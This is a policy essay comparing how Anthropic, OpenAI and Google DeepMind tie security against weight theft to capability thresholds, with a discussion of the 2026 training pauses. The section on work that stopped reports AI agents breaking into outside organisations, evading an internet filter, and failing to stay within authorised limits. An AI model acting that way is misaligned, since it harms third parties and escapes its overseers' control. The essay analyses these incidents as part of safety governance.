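No agency sets security terms for campuses on private land, so the developers there decide how much protection to add. The largest developers have published policies listing the model capabilities that would lead them to add more. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed some work, partly for security, which gives a little evidence of how much delay a company will accept when no law requires it.

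### Three policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to a post on the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026). Each company promises to strengthen its safeguards, including those against theft, when a model reaches a stated level of ability.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 security for models that could greatly help someone carry out a biological attack or cyberattack. It recommended SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it. It added that its own adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

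OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model and during the development of a Critical one. The framework lists security practices but does not tie them to a RAND level. It lets OpenAI relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than that rival. These terms may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios.

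Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Developer | Ability that calls for the most protection against theft | Protection | Effect of competitors |
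|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Automating AI research | About SL4, as a recommendation | May not adopt it if others don't |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical ability in any tracked area | Safeguards during development; no RAND level | May relax safeguards if a rival is careless |
| Anthropic's own plan, 2026 | Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Research into defences against the best-resourced attackers | None |
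| Anthropic's advice to the industry, 2026 | The same, or help with new biological or chemical weapons | About SL4 | Anthropic follows it only in certain situations |

None of the three developers promised SL5. Google DeepMind and OpenAI set a standard but allowed themselves an exception. Anthropic's own plan has no such exception, but it requires less, because a company can research better security and still run a campus that a state could break into.

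### How Anthropic narrowed its promise

Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped these measures into its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which don't correspond to RAND's levels. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

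Anthropic's online history of the policy (2026) includes its non-binding October 2024 plans for ASL-3 security. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and only with approval from more than one person. Anthropic would also plant fake weights as traps and sweep its offices for listening devices. A developer can do all this in existing buildings, which helps explain why Anthropic could later report that it had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost.

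Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state-influenced insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously, Anthropic had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated" state-influenced insiders.

Anthropic reasoned from the harms that ASL-3 was meant to prevent. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which trick the model into ignoring its rules, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated research, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

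That argument is reasonable for weapons, but it does not address the loss of a technical lead. A foreign government that bribes one engineer for the weights and keeps them to itself may never help a terrorist, but could still save months of work. The ASL-3 standard was not designed to prevent this, so a company can comply with it and remain exposed to bribery, one of the most obvious methods a state would use.

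In an online discussion, one critic made the narrower complaint that Anthropic had failed to provide protection it had promised, rather than that its defences were weak. The critic gave the example of a senior executive at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing, deciding to take a copy of the weights. The same concern applies to any rented campus, such as Colossus 1, where the people who run the building don't work for Anthropic.

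### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic gave three reasons for separating its own plans from its advice to the industry.

Anthropic found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the trials ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but thought such uncertain evidence would not persuade other companies or governments to act.

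Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it hoped. It added that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

The RAND argument has weakened, at least for sites that only run finished models, because RAND now thinks developers could build those sites to SL5. RAND's judgement was also only about SL5, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not promise SL4, the level Anthropic recommends to everyone else.

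The explanation is competition. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the policy's new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He thought the change broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. He also found it strange for a company to describe what keeping AI safe would take and then not try very hard to do at least that much itself, since by Anthropic's own account anything less would presumably be insufficient.

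Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made a similar criticism later in 2026, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied to him. thezvi summarises the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. A record of such sacrifices is some reason to trust a company's judgement, but outsiders can rely on it less than on a fixed rule, particularly if the company's leaders or finances change.

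Anthropic wants fixed security rules in law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says frontier developers should secure their whole development environment against threats from inside and outside the company, including well-resourced state actors. Developers would publish an outline of their security and give a government agency the details on request. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which would remove most of its objection to acting alone.

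### When competitors change Anthropic's duties

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, depending on what its competitors do. The first two situations below involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
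| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises fit the earlier example of three developers, in which security was worth most to a company that was far ahead or whose competitors were already secure. They don't require a delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak security. The earlier estimates of developers' security levels suggest that this is the case now.

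Anthropic can still choose to delay in that case, and says it would strongly consider doing so. Since version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, it has stated explicitly that it may pause in circumstances the policy doesn't cover. If it pauses voluntarily, it also decides how long the pause lasts.

The promises also depend on evidence that is hard to get. Under the first, Anthropic has to delay only if it is confident about what its competitors will soon develop, but companies keep unreleased models secret.

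### The threshold for automated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, the one that matters most for state theft. Under version 3.4, a developer meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason.

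Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' normal progress in one year. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing each year and get three times as much from each unit of it. That is a ninefold improvement a year, so doubled progress would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling progress would take much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing and other things.

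In August Anthropic still put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked that estimate using private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

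Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

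Anthropic's own plan now requires it to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched these projects by April. It must also record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The plan does not require any campus to reach a particular level of protection by a particular date.

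Anthropic advises the industry that a company at this threshold should protect its weights well enough that stealing them would not make even users backed by leading states much more able to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably take "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". That may be too low, because SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and a state might mount one to steal an AI that speeds up the development of its successors. Anthropic would adjust the level to the strongest attackers outside a credible safety agreement, so a state that joined one would no longer count as a threat.

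Keeping research secret also makes these judgements harder to check. Zinner reports that Anthropic did not publish some of its forecasts because they might help other developers. Until July, Anthropic had to show its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, partly because some of the contents need to be more compartmentalized within the company. Both measures protect algorithmic secrets but leave fewer people able to object if the company is wrong.

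### Work that stopped in 2026

The year's first pauses were mostly responses to what the companies' own models had done. In July, OpenAI models working by themselves on a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI later put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

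On 7 August OpenAI also said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had Critical hacking ability. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The pause is closer to a measure against theft, since a thief could gain a dangerous hacking tool, but the controls also had to contain a model that might hack its way out.

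OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, after an agent got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Similarly, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, and the company later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

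| Developer and period | What stopped | What came before it | Length | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning before release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Its own models |
| OpenAI, August | Astra work below the new standard | Possible Critical hacking ability | Until the work met the standard | Its own models and theft |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | An agent evaded an internet filter | Until it had more safeguards | Its own models |
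| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments | Break-ins by its models | Several weeks | Its own models |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks | Theft and misalignment |

Some defences work against both theft of the weights and misbehaviour by AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, which hinders both a spy trying to copy the weights and an agent trying to reach a website. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among its safeguards against misbehaviour by its own models. Other measures address only one of these dangers, such as staff vetting, which does not restrain an agent. Pausing training to correct an agent's behaviour does not stop a bribed engineer, so not every pause in 2026 should be counted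 as a delay to keep states out.

Fortune also reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the same month, though the timing doesn't establish why it moved the engineers. The move stopped no training, but Anthropic gave up whatever those engineers would otherwise have built, and outsiders can't tell what that was.

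Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted every frontier developer to slow down in predictable ways that outsiders could verify, and said companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The clearest case of a developer giving up time to protect its weights came at the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described steps Anthropic had taken on its own, and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the passage about the delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei's main reasons were to better secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning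 how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by its Claude models. RAND's list for SL5 includes strict limits on software suppliers, so some of this work points towards state-level security, but Anthropic has not claimed to meet any RAND level.

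This time, the staff transfers affected research directly. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to security, alignment and related projects. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

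Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer three months ahead of its closest American competitor would lose nearly half its lead by delaying six weeks.

The delay is easier to justify against China. Suppose Anthropic has an eight-month lead, a theft would erase all of it, and the chance of theft without better security is 50 per cent. By the earlier formula, a six-week delay is worthwhile if the new measures lower that chance to just under 40 per cent. If a theft would leave Anthropic four months ahead whether or not it had delayed, the measures must lower the chance to about 24 per cent. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the restricted clusters reduce the risk, but the first target is modest. The calculation also counts the whole delay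 as time spent on security, although some of it goes towards better alignment.

The loss may be smaller than six weeks. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. This is plausible because, by the estimate cited earlier, later training will use more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026. A campus can do other work while a pretraining run is delayed. Another commenter replied that if Amodei had misrepresented the pause so publicly, an employee would probably expose him.

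Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good practices because recruits and customers ask for them. Competitors did copy Anthropic's idea of a published safety policy, but that is weak evidence that they would copy the delay, because publishing a policy is much easier than going six weeks without a new pretraining run.

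Another of Amodei's measures makes security more urgent. After training a model more capable than any before it, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using it for research that improves future models, and he would like a law to require 60 to 90 days. Under such a law, a state that stole the weights on the first day could use the model for AI research for up to three months while the developer could not, so a developer should have strong protection in place before training ends.

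### Whether either company lost ground

Neither company fell visibly behind because of these pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it allowed its largest reinforcement learning run to start. Anthropic announced the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while it was still postponing pretraining.

Those release dates show little about the downside of the delay. Anthropic had pretrained the November models before the delay began. It will start training the delayed model in January at the earliest, so any effect on customers will come months later. Even then, outsiders won't know when Anthropic would have released the model without the delay. Companies also postpone releases for commercial reasons or because a model needs more work.

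OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The problem was the model's behaviour, so protecting the weights from a foreign state would not have prevented it.

Benchmark ranks have a different weakness because they compare companies with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026. If each lost six weeks, their order could stay the same even though both lost that time against Chinese developers. If one of them fell in the rankings, the cause might be a competitor's unusually good model rather than the slowdown. A company that feels comfortably ahead may also be more willing to pause, which would make pauses look harmless even if they set companies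 back.

A better measure would compare Anthropic's pre-decision schedule for the delayed model with the actual one, and record how the computing power was used in the meantime. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They might be able to see both schedules, and could publish the difference in weeks without revealing how the model works.
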